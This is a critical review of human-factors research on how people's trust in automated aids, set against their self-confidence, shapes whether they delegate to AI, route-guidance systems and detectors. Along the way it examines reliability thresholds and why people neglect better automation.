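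On each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and, if they had given one, their own. This let them keep checking the AI while working without it, unlike the operator of a pump in manual mode. After each trial, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. The first rating measures a form of trust in the system. Unlike a score on a seven-point scale, it can be compared directly with the AI's accuracy.

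#### Carrying beliefs to the next task

Participants carried some of their belief in the AI from one task to the next. If one person's belief was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next (or 4 points in a simpler regression). Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, because participants believed they were dealing with one system, and its failure at grammar is at least weak evidence that it may be poor at planning trips.

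The size of the effect is also uncertain. Some people may expect more of any AI, which would make their ratings similar across tasks even if experience with one task had no influence on the next. When the researchers compared participants only with themselves, a 10-point difference in one task carried over as 0.4 points in the next, which was indistinguishable from zero. But this test tends to underestimate the effect, because it uses only two transitions per person and the starting belief in one task affects the final belief used to predict the next.

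The random order of the tasks makes it possible to avoid both problems, because chance decided which task came before. In an analysis that used the AI's accuracy in the previous task instead of people's beliefs about it, 10 points of accuracy raised the next starting belief by 0.9 points. At that rate, the starting belief would be about 5 points higher after an AI that had been right 90% of the time than after one that had been right 30% of the time. Experience therefore seems to carry over to the next task, but the effect is fairly small.

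#### Learning from each answer

Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. The researchers had asked them beforehand what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong, and used the replies to calculate how much weight each person gave to the initial belief compared with new evidence. For example, if someone's initial belief is 70% and carries as much weight as nine observed answers, one wrong answer should lower it by 7 points, to 63%. A participant who updated at the average rate would lower it by about 3.5 points.

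The estimated rate was 0.52 with the strictest checks on these hypothetical replies and between 0.47 and 0.49 with looser ones, so it doesn't depend much on which replies count as valid. But people may not be good at predicting how they would react to an error. Random mistakes in their replies would also make the estimated rate too low, so the true rate could be somewhat closer to 1.

#### Deciding who answers

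The main result for the T-SC rule comes from a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the person's latest ratings of belief in the AI and self-confidence. Both ratings ran from 0 to 1 in this analysis.

| Model | Belief in the AI | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Belief only | 1.82 | not included |
| Self-confidence only | not included | −1.12 |
| Both | 1.92 | −1.54 |

In the model that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of delegation by about 21%, while a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. Both effects were clearly significant. The coefficient for self-confidence is larger when the model includes belief, as we would expect if people who rate themselves highly also tend to rate the AI highly. If the model leaves out belief, their belief in the AI hides part of the effect of their self-confidence.

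According to the abstract, beliefs about the AI "primarily" drive delegation, and self-confidence has an independent effect. The introduction states that self-confidence did not predict delegation once beliefs were taken into account, which contradicts the regression. Even "primarily" looks too strong, because the coefficient for self-confidence is 80% as large as the one for belief. The coefficients differ in size by 0.38, and the standard error of that difference would be about 0.47 if the errors in the two estimates were independent. The data are therefore compatible with equal and opposite weights, as the T-SC rule requires. The influence of each rating also depends on how much it varies between people and trials, which the coefficients do not show.

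Differences between the tasks are harder to interpret. Belief in the AI had its strongest effect on delegation in the grammar task and its weakest in the picture task. Biswas and colleagues suggest that people already delegated so often in the picture task that stronger belief could add little. At the same level of belief, people also delegated more in the travel and picture tasks than in the grammar task. But each level of accuracy was tested in only one task, and the tasks were not equally difficult. People may have delegated travel planning more than grammar because it took more effort or because they felt less able to do it, rather than because the AI was right twice as often. To separate these explanations, the experiment would also need a grammar assistant that is right 90% of the time and a travel planner that is right 30% of the time.

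### When the difference is the same but the ratings are not

Two dispatchers can have the same T-SC but very different ratings. One might rate the planner at 9 and herself at 8, while the other gives ratings of 3 and 2. The rule predicts the same choice for both unless their personal biases differ.

The regression by Biswas and colleagues can be used to check roughly whether the level of the two ratings matters once we know the gap between them. If a person who rates the AI 40 and herself 30 delegates half the time, the regression predicts that a person who gives ratings of 90 and 80 will delegate about 55% of the time in the same task. This small difference suggests that the level matters little. However, the regression assumed that each rating has a constant effect on the log-odds of delegating and did not test whether the effect of one depends on the other, so it could have missed a more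 complicated pattern.

Equal differences need not be equally important. An automated planner that is right in 99% of cases makes half as many errors as a dispatcher who is right in 98%. If the figures are 51% and 50%, the planner makes almost as many errors as she does. Someone who cares about rare but serious errors might delegate in the first case but not in the second.

Laboratory tasks also leave out options people have when both ratings are low. A dispatcher who trusts neither the planner nor herself might ask a colleague, delay the car or check the proposed route on another map. T-SC can at most predict whether she prefers to rely on the planner or on herself, and she may have good reason to do neither.

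### Inertia in the choice of mode

It is still an open question whether comparing trust with self-confidence causes operators to choose manual or automatic control. The question is complicated by people's tendency to stay in the mode they are already using. Gao and Lee tried to explain this tendency with decision field theory, in which a person's preference builds up over time until it is strong enough for a decision.

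In their model, an operator first forms a belief about how capable the automation is and how capable she is herself. Each belief slowly pulls the corresponding attitude towards it:

new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief in the automation + random variation

Self-confidence follows the same equation, with belief in one's own ability in place of belief in the automation. s determines how quickly attitudes respond to new information. The operator's preference is trust minus self-confidence (T − SC), and she switches only when it crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 0.27, she switches from automatic to manual when T − SC falls below −0.27, and back when it rises above +0.27.

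This can produce behaviour that contradicts the original rule. Suppose the operator's self-confidence stays at 0.70, and a fault reduces the automation's capability from 0.90 to 0.20 for two trials. The table uses Gao and Lee's values of s = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.27. For simplicity, it omits the random variation and assumes that the operator notices every change immediately.

| Trial | Trust | T-SC | Mode |
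|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.90 | +0.20 | Automatic |
| First trial with the fault | 0.55 | −0.15 | Automatic |
| Second trial with the fault | 0.38 | −0.33 | Manual |
| First trial after repair | 0.64 | −0.06 | Manual |
| Second trial after repair | 0.77 | +0.07 | Manual |
| Much later | almost 0.90 | almost +0.20 | Manual |

The operator's trust recovers completely, yet she keeps working by hand, even though she used automatic mode at the same level of trust minus self-confidence (T-SC) before the fault. Someone who saw only her choices would think she still distrusted the automation. In the full model, random variation would eventually push her preference over the threshold, but the plant could still lose many trials of better automatic control because of two brief faults.

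Gao and Lee compared the model with data from Katrina See's 2002 experiment, in which 24 people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others. Half of the participants heard sounds that reflected the plant's state, and the rest heard unrelated noise. Most participants stayed in one mode for an entire trial, as a model with a threshold would predict. The model explained 74 to 79% of the variance in the four conditions. In one condition, the fit dropped to 6% when the threshold was removed and to 4% when it was set to 0.7, which made the first choice practically permanent.

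These figures support the idea of inertia more than the particular equations. Gao and Lee fitted several of the parameters to the data and did not test the model on a new experiment. Every trial also began in automatic mode, so some of the apparent preference for automation may have come from operators leaving the starting setting alone.

### Whether using a system raises trust in it

Using automation may also influence how much people trust it. Patton discusses the engineer Thomas Sheridan's 1989 suggestion that people come to trust what they depend on because they want to be able to trust it. A dispatcher who has handed her routes to the planner for weeks might rate it highly partly to justify doing so. T-SC would then match her choices even if it had not caused them.

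Gao and Lee's model also includes a less emotional explanation, which is that operators learn about a mode by using it. In their simulations, operators returned to repaired automation more slowly if they could observe its performance only while it was switched on. Meanwhile, an operator who works by hand gets practice and may become more confident. An error could therefore lower T-SC (trust minus self-confidence) twice, first by reducing trust and then by giving the operator more experience of manual control.

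Carragher and colleagues measured trust and self-confidence before and after participants used the facial recognition system. Average trust rose from 7.46 to 7.78, and self-confidence rose from 5.90 to 6.26. Without a group that continued unaided, we cannot tell whether the system caused either change, since practice alone might raise self-confidence. Because the two increases were similar, average T-SC stayed at about 1.5 and did not shift in the system's favour.

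Biswas and colleagues partly avoided the problem by predicting each choice from ratings participants had given earlier, which that choice could not have caused. But previous choices could still explain both the rating and the next choice, because someone who has delegated for several trials may rate the AI higher as a result and then delegate again out of habit. This should be less of a problem on the first trial of each task, when participants had not yet used the AI for that task. Self-confidence did not significantly predict delegation on those trials (coefficient −0.23), but with only 720 such choices, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.4 to 1.0, which includes the effect of −1.12 found across all trials.

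To test directly whether operators choose between manual and automatic control by comparing their trust with their self-confidence, researchers would have to change one of these beliefs and nothing else. An automation fault can't do this, because it also gives the operator an immediate reason to intervene, even if her trust doesn't change. Researchers could instead give randomly chosen participants false scores on their practice trials, which would change their self-confidence but not their skill or the system. If the comparison causes the choice, participants given inflated scores should choose manual control more often.

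## How much error drivers accept from route guidance

Traffic changes during a trip, so a route guidance system will sometimes report a clear road that turns out to be jammed. In the mid-1990s, the US government wanted to know how accurate such systems had to be before drivers would trust and use them. *Driver Acceptance of Unreliable Traffic Information in Familiar and Unfamiliar Settings* (Kantowitz, Hanowski and Kantowitz, 1997) reports an experiment on this question. The Federal Highway Administration's *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems* (1998) describes the experiment in full.

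### The Battelle simulator

The experiment took place at Battelle, a research organisation with a transport laboratory in Seattle. The participants were 24 men and 24 women aged 18 to 35, who had driven in Seattle for almost five years on average. Each sat in front of two screens. One played video of the road as if through a windscreen, and the other showed a map of the road network, divided into sections called links. Drivers could ask the system at any time how heavy the traffic was on a link. They then chose their next link, watched the video of it and saw whether the report had been right.

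Each trip covered seven links and began with a possible bonus of $15. A link that was not on the best route cost the driver between 5 cents and $2.14, depending on the time lost. A link with heavy traffic also cost her half of whatever bonus remained. After every link, she rated her trust in the system and her self-confidence from 0 to 100.

Each driver made two trips through Seattle and two through "New City", which the researchers assembled from footage of other roads in northwest Washington. New City had the same road network as Seattle, rotated by 90 degrees. Half of the drivers took the trips in the order Seattle, New City, New City, Seattle, and the other half started and ended in New City. On the first two trips, every traffic report was right. On the last two, the system was 71% accurate for one group and 43% accurate for the other.

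| | 71% group | 43% group |
|---|---|---|
| Links with wrong reports on trips 3 and 4 | Second and sixth | Second, fourth, fifth and sixth |
| Wrong reports over all four trips | 4 of 28 | 8 of 28 |
| Accuracy over all four trips | 86% | 71% |

The errors were harmful when the system reported light traffic but the driver ran into heavy traffic, and harmless when it reported heavy traffic but the road was clear.

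### How drivers reacted to wrong reports

Drivers' trust fell when a report was wrong and recovered when later reports were right. Trust was lower and recovered less in the 43% group, but that group had fewer chances to regain it. After their first wrong report, they got one right report and then three wrong ones in a row, whereas the 71% group got three right reports between their two wrong ones. The weaker recovery therefore does not necessarily mean that repeated errors make drivers slower to regain trust.

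In the 43% group, trust minus self-confidence (T-SC) turned negative on the last two trips, which predicts that drivers would prefer their own judgment. In the 71% group, it stayed positive but declined over the four trips. The Federal Highway Administration report warns against giving this decline much weight, because difference scores are noisy. The two groups' scores had already diverged on the second trip, when both were still getting perfect information.

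Trust averaged 68.8 after harmful errors and 71.3 after harmless ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The test result is hard to interpret because it has 1,338 degrees of freedom, although with 24 drivers in each group, at most 288 ratings can have followed a wrong report. Still, the difference is small given that a harmful error could cost a driver half of her remaining bonus. Muir and Moray had also found that faults lowered trust even when they did not affect the plant's output.

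Before each trip, the drivers marked on a paper map the route they expected to take. They kept to 64.6% of it when the traffic reports were accurate, but only 47.5% when some were wrong. They also asked for more reports when some were wrong, 34.8 per trip instead of 27.3. Both changes are sensible responses to uncertainty, but drivers who had given up on the system would probably have asked for fewer reports and kept closer to their own plans.

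Drivers could not stop using the system completely, because the simulator made them request a link's traffic report before entering that link. The experiment therefore did not directly measure control allocation. The researchers' conclusion that drivers will ignore the advice of a very inaccurate system is a prediction from the negative T-SC scores.

### Why it matters whether drivers know the area

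Drivers trusted the system about equally in both cities, but their self-confidence averaged 76.6 in Seattle and 71.7 in New City, so T-SC was lower in Seattle. A driver with average self-confidence and a trust rating of 74 in both cities would have a T-SC of −2.6 in Seattle and +2.3 in New City. The T-SC rule predicts that she would prefer her own judgment at home and the system's advice away from home. In the data, a city's average T-SC fell below zero only in Seattle, and only when the reports were inaccurate.

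The penalties fit this explanation. Even with perfect information, drivers lost $10.34 per trip in Seattle and $8.67 in New City. They asked for about as many reports in both cities, so they had the information in Seattle but used it less well. The researchers suggest that drivers may have averaged the reports with their memory of how busy each road usually is. Such memories add little and can easily mislead when every report is right, but they might help on a real commute with a flawed system.

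One result is harder to explain by self-confidence. On the first and fourth trips, drivers in Seattle followed 48.2% of the route they had marked beforehand, compared with 66.7% in New City. If greater self-confidence in Seattle made drivers rely on their own judgment, we would expect them to stick to their plans more there. The Federal Highway Administration report calls the result consistent with greater self-confidence. Confident drivers may be more willing to improvise, but if self-confidence can lead drivers either to keep to their plans or to depart from them, it is hard to say which result would have counted against the explanation.

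The researchers also conclude that wrong information did more harm in Seattle. The penalties do not show this, since they rose less in Seattle than in New City when accuracy dropped. Penalties in Seattle may have had less room to rise, because no trip could cost more than $13.

Earlier experiments on familiarity had produced conflicting results. Bonsall and Parry (1991) used an invented road network and found that drivers accepted less advice as they got to know it. Allen and colleagues (1991) used a real network in southern California and found no difference between people who knew the area and those who did not, possibly because few participants knew it well. The two studies also involved different kinds of familiarity. In an invented network, people learn the roads and the guidance system at the same time, so greater familiarity with either could explain why they accept less advice. The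 Battelle experiment partly separates the two. Its drivers already knew Seattle, and a second trip with the accurate system did not lower their trust, though it did reduce their penalties from $9.80 to $9.20.

If drivers are less willing to accept route guidance in a familiar city because they are more confident in their own navigation, the same system should be easier to sell to visitors in rental cars than to people driving in their home city. The researchers draw this conclusion and expect private buyers to demand higher accuracy.

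### Is 71% accurate enough?

The Federal Highway Administration report recommends that designers aim for more than 71% accuracy. That figure is more precise than the experiment supports, because the experiment tested only two levels of accuracy, 43% and 71%. The point at which drivers stop accepting the guidance could lie anywhere between them. A third group with three wrong links out of seven, or 57% accuracy, would have narrowed the range. The researchers call for more work on the levels in between.

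The inaccurate trips also always came last, so any difference between accurate and inaccurate trips could partly reflect practice, boredom or the contrast with a perfect start. Comparing the 71% group with the 43% group avoids this problem, since both met their first errors on the third trip. But it does not show how drivers would react to a system that is 71% accurate from the first day. In the 2025 colour experiment by Holland and Neyedli, trust followed the aid's initial reliability and not its later changes. Drivers might never trust a system that starts at 71% as much as the Battelle drivers trusted theirs after two perfect trips.

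The level of accuracy that drivers accepted also depends on the time period used to measure it. As the table shows, the system used by the 43% group was right on 71% of the links over the whole experiment. If drivers judged it by its entire record, T-SC turned negative at 71%, and the level they accepted was 86%. The quick falls and recoveries in trust suggest that drivers gave more weight to recent reports, which favours the published figures, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Accuracy also depends on whether drivers think in terms of links or whole trips. Those who think in terms of whole trips would have said that both systems were partly wrong on each of the last two.

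The report also calls 71% accuracy "useful", but nobody drove without traffic information, so we cannot tell whether the 71% system was better than no information. Most of the links had light traffic, so a driver who expected every road to be clear might have been right about as often as the system.

### Two other experiments with route aids

Ma's (2006) dissertation, *The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness*, included a condition without navigation advice. Twenty people drove through a simulated suburb, taking directions either from a person on a mobile phone or from an automated aid on a separate display. The directions were 100, 80 or 60% accurate, depending on the trial. In the control condition, participants found their way with a map while the aid gave them a telemarketing survey instead of directions.

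At the start, drivers trusted the automated aid more than the human one and expected fewer errors from it. Trust in both declined as accuracy fell. The decline looked steeper for the automated aid, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 20 drivers split between two aids, only a large difference would have been significant.

Drivers made more mistakes when the directions were less accurate, but they made the most in the control condition, where they had no directions and answered a survey while reading a map. The survey made reading the map harder, so the comparison probably overstates how much drivers benefited from directions that were wrong 40% of the time.

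*Decision Support Systems for Route Planning* (Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman, 2022) studied people who check a machine's plans before anyone drives. Participants worked through four delivery scenarios, each with a different simulated "bot" that recommended where to send trucks with an accuracy between 40 and 100%. They could correct the recommendation before rating their trust in the bot.

Participants appropriately trusted the less accurate bots less, but the plans they approved were worse whenever the bot was imperfect. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants anchored on the bot's answer, meaning that they started from it and changed it too little. This is plausible, but some drop in plan quality was almost inevitable. Participants could get full marks with a perfect bot by changing nothing, while with an imperfect bot they had to find the errors. The comparison shows that they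 missed some of these errors, but it doesn't show that they would have planned better routes alone.

Participants who reported more experience with route planning and AI algorithms were worse at checking the bots' recommendations. The bots came with different explanations of how they allocated trucks, and participants understood and trusted a simple written one more than a flowchart or annotated tables. They evidently knew how far to trust a bot in general but not which of its recommendations were wrong.

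### When an aid is worse than none

The best-known estimate of how accurate an aid must be to help comes from Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. In 2007, they collected experiments that compared people's performance on a task with and without an imperfect aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains their method. Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies, giving 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons between several levels of reliability received 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63–77%). Below this threshold, an aid was more likely to worsen performance than to improve it.

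In these studies, people could see all the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes, so they could have ignored it. If they did worse with the aid than without it, they presumably followed bad advice or gave the aid attention they needed elsewhere.

The 70% threshold does not carry over easily to route guidance, because a driver cannot see the traffic three links ahead. If she would otherwise be guessing, a system that is right 60% of the time might still help her.

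Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with stricter rules for including studies, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Instead of counting significant results, they measured how large each effect was, using Cohen's d. This is the difference between performance with and without the aid, divided by the standard deviation. Their regression line was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

An aid that is 80% reliable should improve performance by about one standard deviation, and one that is 60% reliable should lower it by just over a third of a standard deviation. The predicted effect is zero at 65% reliability, close to the original estimate. But the 95% confidence interval for that zero point runs from 39 to 72%, and reliability explained only 24% of the variance in the effects.

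The evidence for a general threshold near 70% is thin. With aids that were right 67% of the time, people in one visual search experiment improved by about three standard deviations, while air traffic controllers in another study hardly improved at all. Operators of simulated drones did slightly worse even with an aid that was right 80% of the time. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, with similar tasks. Without those studies, there would be no crossing point between harm and benefit to estimate. Two analyses arrived at similar thresholds, but they shared most of their data.

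Reliability figures can also mislead. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It passed the 65% reliability mark when they counted every pair of aircraft it correctly left alone, and failed when they counted none. Most pairs are never in danger, so a designer can make such a system look more reliable by counting more of the easy cases. The same could happen with a route planner if every empty road at night counted as a success.

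#### An aid that is no better than guessing

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, tested an aid far below the threshold. University students in Taiwan judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, either alone or with suggestions from a simulated aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. Some shapes were easy to classify and others were difficult. Participants learned after each trial whether they had been right.

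The 50% aid slowed people down but did not clearly make them less accurate. The 82% aid helped slightly, and only with the difficult shapes. In the first experiment, where each session had a single aid, people were about one percentage point more accurate on those shapes with the 82% aid than without it, a difference that could have been due to chance. In the second, where the aids alternated at random, the improvement was statistically significant.

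In the first experiment, people were less accurate when the 82% aid was wrong than when it was right, whereas it made no significant difference whether the 50% aid was right or wrong. They apparently relied on the more accurate aid and therefore followed some of its errors. The experiment may understate this problem, because Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 participants for getting fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the 82% aid misled them. They took these low scores as a sign of inattention, but someone who relied heavily on the aid would have scored just as low.

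The students could ignore bad advice more easily than the drone operators could, because the students had only one task, could see the shape directly, and got immediate feedback. A useless aid may do more harm when people are busy with something else.

### Accepting an aid and benefiting from it

Whether a driver accepts a system depends on how she judges its ability and her own, but the benefit depends on their actual abilities and on whether she can tell when the system is wrong. Perceived and actual ability can differ in either direction. People who underestimate their own ability, as participants did in the face-matching experiment by Carragher and colleagues, may accept an aid that makes them worse. The Battelle drivers in Seattle, by contrast, lost money because they made too little use of reports that were always right.

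People do not seem to have a fixed level of accuracy at which they start using an aid. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined the results of earlier experiments with automated alarms. The more often the alarms were right, the more often people acted on them without first checking other information. The same was true when the system gave no alarm. A driver might therefore use a mediocre route planner all the time but check each route against the map, and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether she accepts it.

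An aid can also free an operator's attention for other tasks. In Schuler's experiments, participants looked for threats in images while doing a separate tracking task. They learned to accept less accuracy in finding threats so they could give more attention to tracking. The Battelle participants only had to choose links and watch videos of them. A driver who also has to steer through traffic may welcome a planner that chooses slightly worse routes than she would, if it saves her the work of choosing them.

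## The user's own errors and the preference for manual control

A dispatcher who plans routes by hand will also choose some slow routes. If she decides between manual and automatic mode by comparing her self-confidence with her trust in the planner, her own errors should make her use the planner more, by about as much as the same number of planner errors would make her use it less. Experiments suggest that people's own errors affect this choice less than the machine's errors do, and that many people keep a task for themselves even when a machine does it better.

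### Errors in both modes

De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) had participants do 10 route-planning trials by hand and 10 in automatic mode, and varied the error rate in both. Participants then did six more trials in whichever mode they liked.

A high automation error rate lowered trust in the planner more than a high manual error rate lowered self-confidence. Trust minus self-confidence (T-SC) strongly predicted how many of the six free trials a participant ran in automatic mode. The results suggested that people are biased towards their own ability.

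Researchers usually cannot control how many mistakes a participant makes by hand, but it is easier when she depends on the computer to tell her whether a route was good. In the London experiment of the same year, de Vries and Midden let participants believe that the computer checked each route against a database of real journeys. Students who did not know London's traffic could not verify this feedback, so a researcher could use it to set the error rate in either mode. However, a participant who has chosen a route carefully may not believe that it was slow. She has less reason to defend the planner's routes, so her own errors might affect her less simply because she doubts some of them.

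Varying both the planner's and the person's error rates tests the T-SC rule better than varying the planner's alone. The table shows what two accounts predict when the planner and the person each get two or five routes in ten wrong. The numbers are invented.

| Wrong routes in automatic mode | Wrong routes in manual mode | Prediction if only trust matters | Prediction from T-SC |
|---|---|---|---|
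| 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Mostly automatic | No preference |
| 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Mostly automatic | Mostly automatic |
| 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Mostly manual | Mostly manual |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Mostly manual | No preference |

An experiment that varied only the planner's errors might compare the first and third rows. Both accounts predict fewer automatic choices in the third, so the result could not show which account is right. In the other two rows, the person's record changes while the planner's stays the same. If only trust matters, this change should not affect the choice of mode.

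The design also gives everyone the same amount of experience with each mode, whereas an operator who can choose from the start may abandon a mode and stop learning about it. Participants choose freely after the errors have occurred, so they do not switch to manual control just because a fault needs fixing at that moment.

Manual errors lowered self-confidence less than automation errors lowered trust, but this finding is harder to interpret. People have years of experience with their own sense of direction and none with a new planner, so ten trials should change their belief about themselves less than their belief about the planner. Suppose a participant expects both herself and the planner to be right 80% of the time. Her belief about the planner carries as much weight as five observed routes, and her belief about herself as much as 20. If each then gets five of ten routes wrong, her estimate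 for the planner should fall to 60%, but her estimate for herself only to 70%. She would then prefer manual control, even though the two records were identical and she had treated every error in the same way.

This explanation requires that her earlier experience is relevant. Finding the way to a friend's house is probably weak evidence of how well she can dispatch cars across an unfamiliar city, and a participant who gives it as much weight as 20 trials may be overconfident after all.

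### What the preference costs

Suppose an automated planner is right 80% of the time and a dispatcher 70%. If she uses the planner for all six free choices, she can expect 4.8 good routes, compared with 4.2 if she does all six by hand. Each manual choice therefore lowers the expected number of good routes by 0.1.

She is unlikely to notice a loss this small. If chance determines which routes go wrong, six routes by hand will turn out better than six from the planner about 23% of the time, and equally good another 25% of the time. Even after ten trials in each mode, about 40% of such dispatchers would have a manual record at least as good as the planner's. Many could therefore prefer manual control without any bias, simply because of what they had seen. But a dispatcher who routes 200 cars a day by hand would send 20 more of them the wrong way each day than if she used the planner.

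According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), operators often rely too little on alarm systems. When they do, the operator and the alarm together distinguish danger from normal conditions less well than the alarm would alone.

### Appraisal errors and intent errors

Suppose a dispatcher is right 70% of the time and an automated planner is right 80% of the time. If she still plans by hand, she may be making one of two mistakes. She may believe that she is right 85% of the time, in which case her choice is reasonable given that false belief. Or she may know both accuracy rates and still choose to rely on herself.

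In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) call a false estimate of which option is better an appraisal error, and knowingly choosing the worse option an action error. They also describe recognition errors, in which an operator does not realise that she can choose between automatic and manual control. Later work from the same group uses "intent error" for an operator's unwillingness to use automation that she knows is better.

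Showing operators accurate scores should correct an appraisal error but not an intent error. A dispatcher who makes an intent error already knows that the planner performs better than she does, so telling her again will not help.

T-SC can predict choices well in either case. Suppose three participants have T-SC scores of −2, 0 and +2 and choose automatic mode in zero, two and four of the six free trials. The scores predict the number of automatic choices perfectly, but the participant who rates the planner and herself equally still works by hand twice as often as she uses the planner. A strong relationship between T-SC and choices therefore does not rule out an additional preference for manual control. To find one, researchers have to check what people choose when their two ratings are equal. The preference is already present in people's beliefs if they rate themselves above the planner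 when both have equal records, but it arises after those beliefs are formed if they give equal ratings and still choose manual control.

Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, examined whether rivalry with the machine leads to intent errors. They named this the John Henry effect, after the American folk hero who raced a steam drill. They expected that the more operators had personally invested in performing well without automation, the less willing they would be to use it. On this view, a dispatcher who is proud of knowing the city might resist the planner more as it improves, because it then threatens something she values.

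### Choosing one's own answers over a better record

The clearest evidence for intent errors comes from a series of 1999 experiments, described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), in which students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. They saw about 200 pictures of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, each for about three quarters of a second. About half of the pictures contained a soldier. After saying whether they had seen one and how confident they were, the students were shown the answer from a "contrast detector", supposedly a computer program that scanned the picture for signs of a human being.

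After the last picture, the researchers told some participants how many errors they and the detector had made. Participants could then earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and they chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose to rely on their own decisions.

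After 200 trials, Moes and colleagues (1999) told college students that an automated aid had made half as many errors as they had, yet 67% of the students still chose to ignore the aid's decisions.

The description suggests that the ten trials came from the 200 that participants had already completed. If so, many of the usual reasons for doing a task oneself do not apply. Participants could not improve with practice or correct mistakes, and using their own answers took no more work than using the detector's. Those who believed the scores but still chose their own answers gave up money for no practical benefit.

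But very little money was at stake. Someone who had made 40 errors in 200 trials could expect $4.00 in coupons from her own answers, or $4.50 from those of a detector that had made 20 errors. Many people would pay 50 cents for the satisfaction of being judged on their own work, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do when a wrong decision could injure someone.

Dzindolet and colleagues predict that people would have neglected the detector less if the rewards or penalties had been larger. Yet according to their general framework, high stakes lead people to put more effort into the task themselves and use automation less, which could make neglect worse. They note that some soldiers interviewed after the Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems. But a cockpit or a battlefield differs from a cafeteria in many ways besides the size of the reward, so these interviews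 do not show whether higher stakes increase neglect.

#### The reasons participants gave

The researchers asked participants to justify their choices in writing. In one experiment, 23% said they trusted the detector less than themselves. If the detector was better than they were, this was an appraisal error.

Some participants had learned that they and the detector had made about the same number of errors. Of these, 71% explained that they would not earn more by relying on it. They were right, but they would not have earned less either, so this doesn't explain why they chose themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that using their own answers gave them an illusion of control, the feeling of influencing an outcome that one cannot affect. These choices are evidence of a preference but not of a mistake, because participants could expect to earn about the same either way.

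Others wrote that it was right to be paid for their own performance. One student said this "seems more 'fair' to me". Such reasons were more common among participants whose aid was supposedly another person (44%) than among those with the automated detector (17%). The difference makes sense, since being paid for another student's work seems more objectionable than being paid for a program's.

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) found evidence against fairness as the main reason for self-reliance. Nearly 275 students each took part in one of three experiments with a visual detection task, and they generally preferred to rely on themselves. They rated automated aids more favourably than human ones, but were more likely to neglect an automated aid when making decisions. If fairness were the main reason, people should avoid human aids more than automated ones.

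Dzindolet and colleagues attribute this contradiction to a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines hardly ever make mistakes. In the earlier Fort Sill work, for example, participants expected before they started that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 trials and that a previous participant would make about 46. With those expectations, 30 errors would be disappointing from the detector but a pleasant surprise from a person.

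The schema can explain why people neglect automated aids more than human ones, but not why they prefer their own judgment to both. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants in an X-ray screening task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often neglected both. At least part of the preference for manual control therefore seems to come from favoring one's own judgment over any adviser's, rather than from disliking machines.

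#### When the advice comes first

People do not always ignore aids. In a related Fort Sill experiment, participants saw the detector's decision before they gave their own. They knew it was right in 60, 75 or 90% of cases, depending on the group. They made errors in 27% of the trials in which the detector was wrong and 13% of those in which it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that when the advice came first, participants were more likely to misuse the detector than to neglect it.

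The two percentages cannot show this. Even someone who gave the advice exactly the right weight would make more errors when it was wrong, because it would still influence their answers. The participant and the detector might also both have missed a well-hidden soldier, so their errors would coincide even if the participant ignored the advice. The comparison with the coupon experiments is also uneven, because the percentages measure answers to individual pictures, while the coupon experiments measure a single decision about whose answers should count. A dispatcher may be happy to consider the planner's suggestions but still refuse to let it plan the whole day.

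#### Whether feedback helps

Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce (2000) found that participants in the Fort Sill task neglected the detector less when they received feedback on its superior performance after each picture, at the end, or both. Some of the neglect probably came from false beliefs about who was better, since better information would not change a preference that was purely a matter of intent. False beliefs do not seem to be the whole explanation, because the 81% who chose themselves had already seen the scores, although many of them may not have believed what the researchers told them.

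### How people explain their own errors and the system's

A dispatcher who picks a street herself may blame a burst water main when the car arrives late. Burst mains are rare, so this explanation leaves her self-confidence intact. If the planner had picked the same street, she might conclude that its software is bad, which would give her reason to expect more late cars.

Van Dongen and van Maanen found in 2006 that people explained a system's errors differently from their own. They took the system's errors as evidence of its characteristics and often overlooked temporary or uncontrollable causes. *A framework for explaining reliance on decision aids* (2013), by the same two researchers, proposes a broader account of why people use advice.

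This difference in explanations could account for the result from de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis. If participants blamed their own bad routes on unfamiliar streets or a moment's inattention, a high manual error rate would lower their self-confidence only a little. They would take the planner's bad routes as evidence of how it works, so their trust in it would fall further. This connection is a conjecture because the two experiments involved different tasks.

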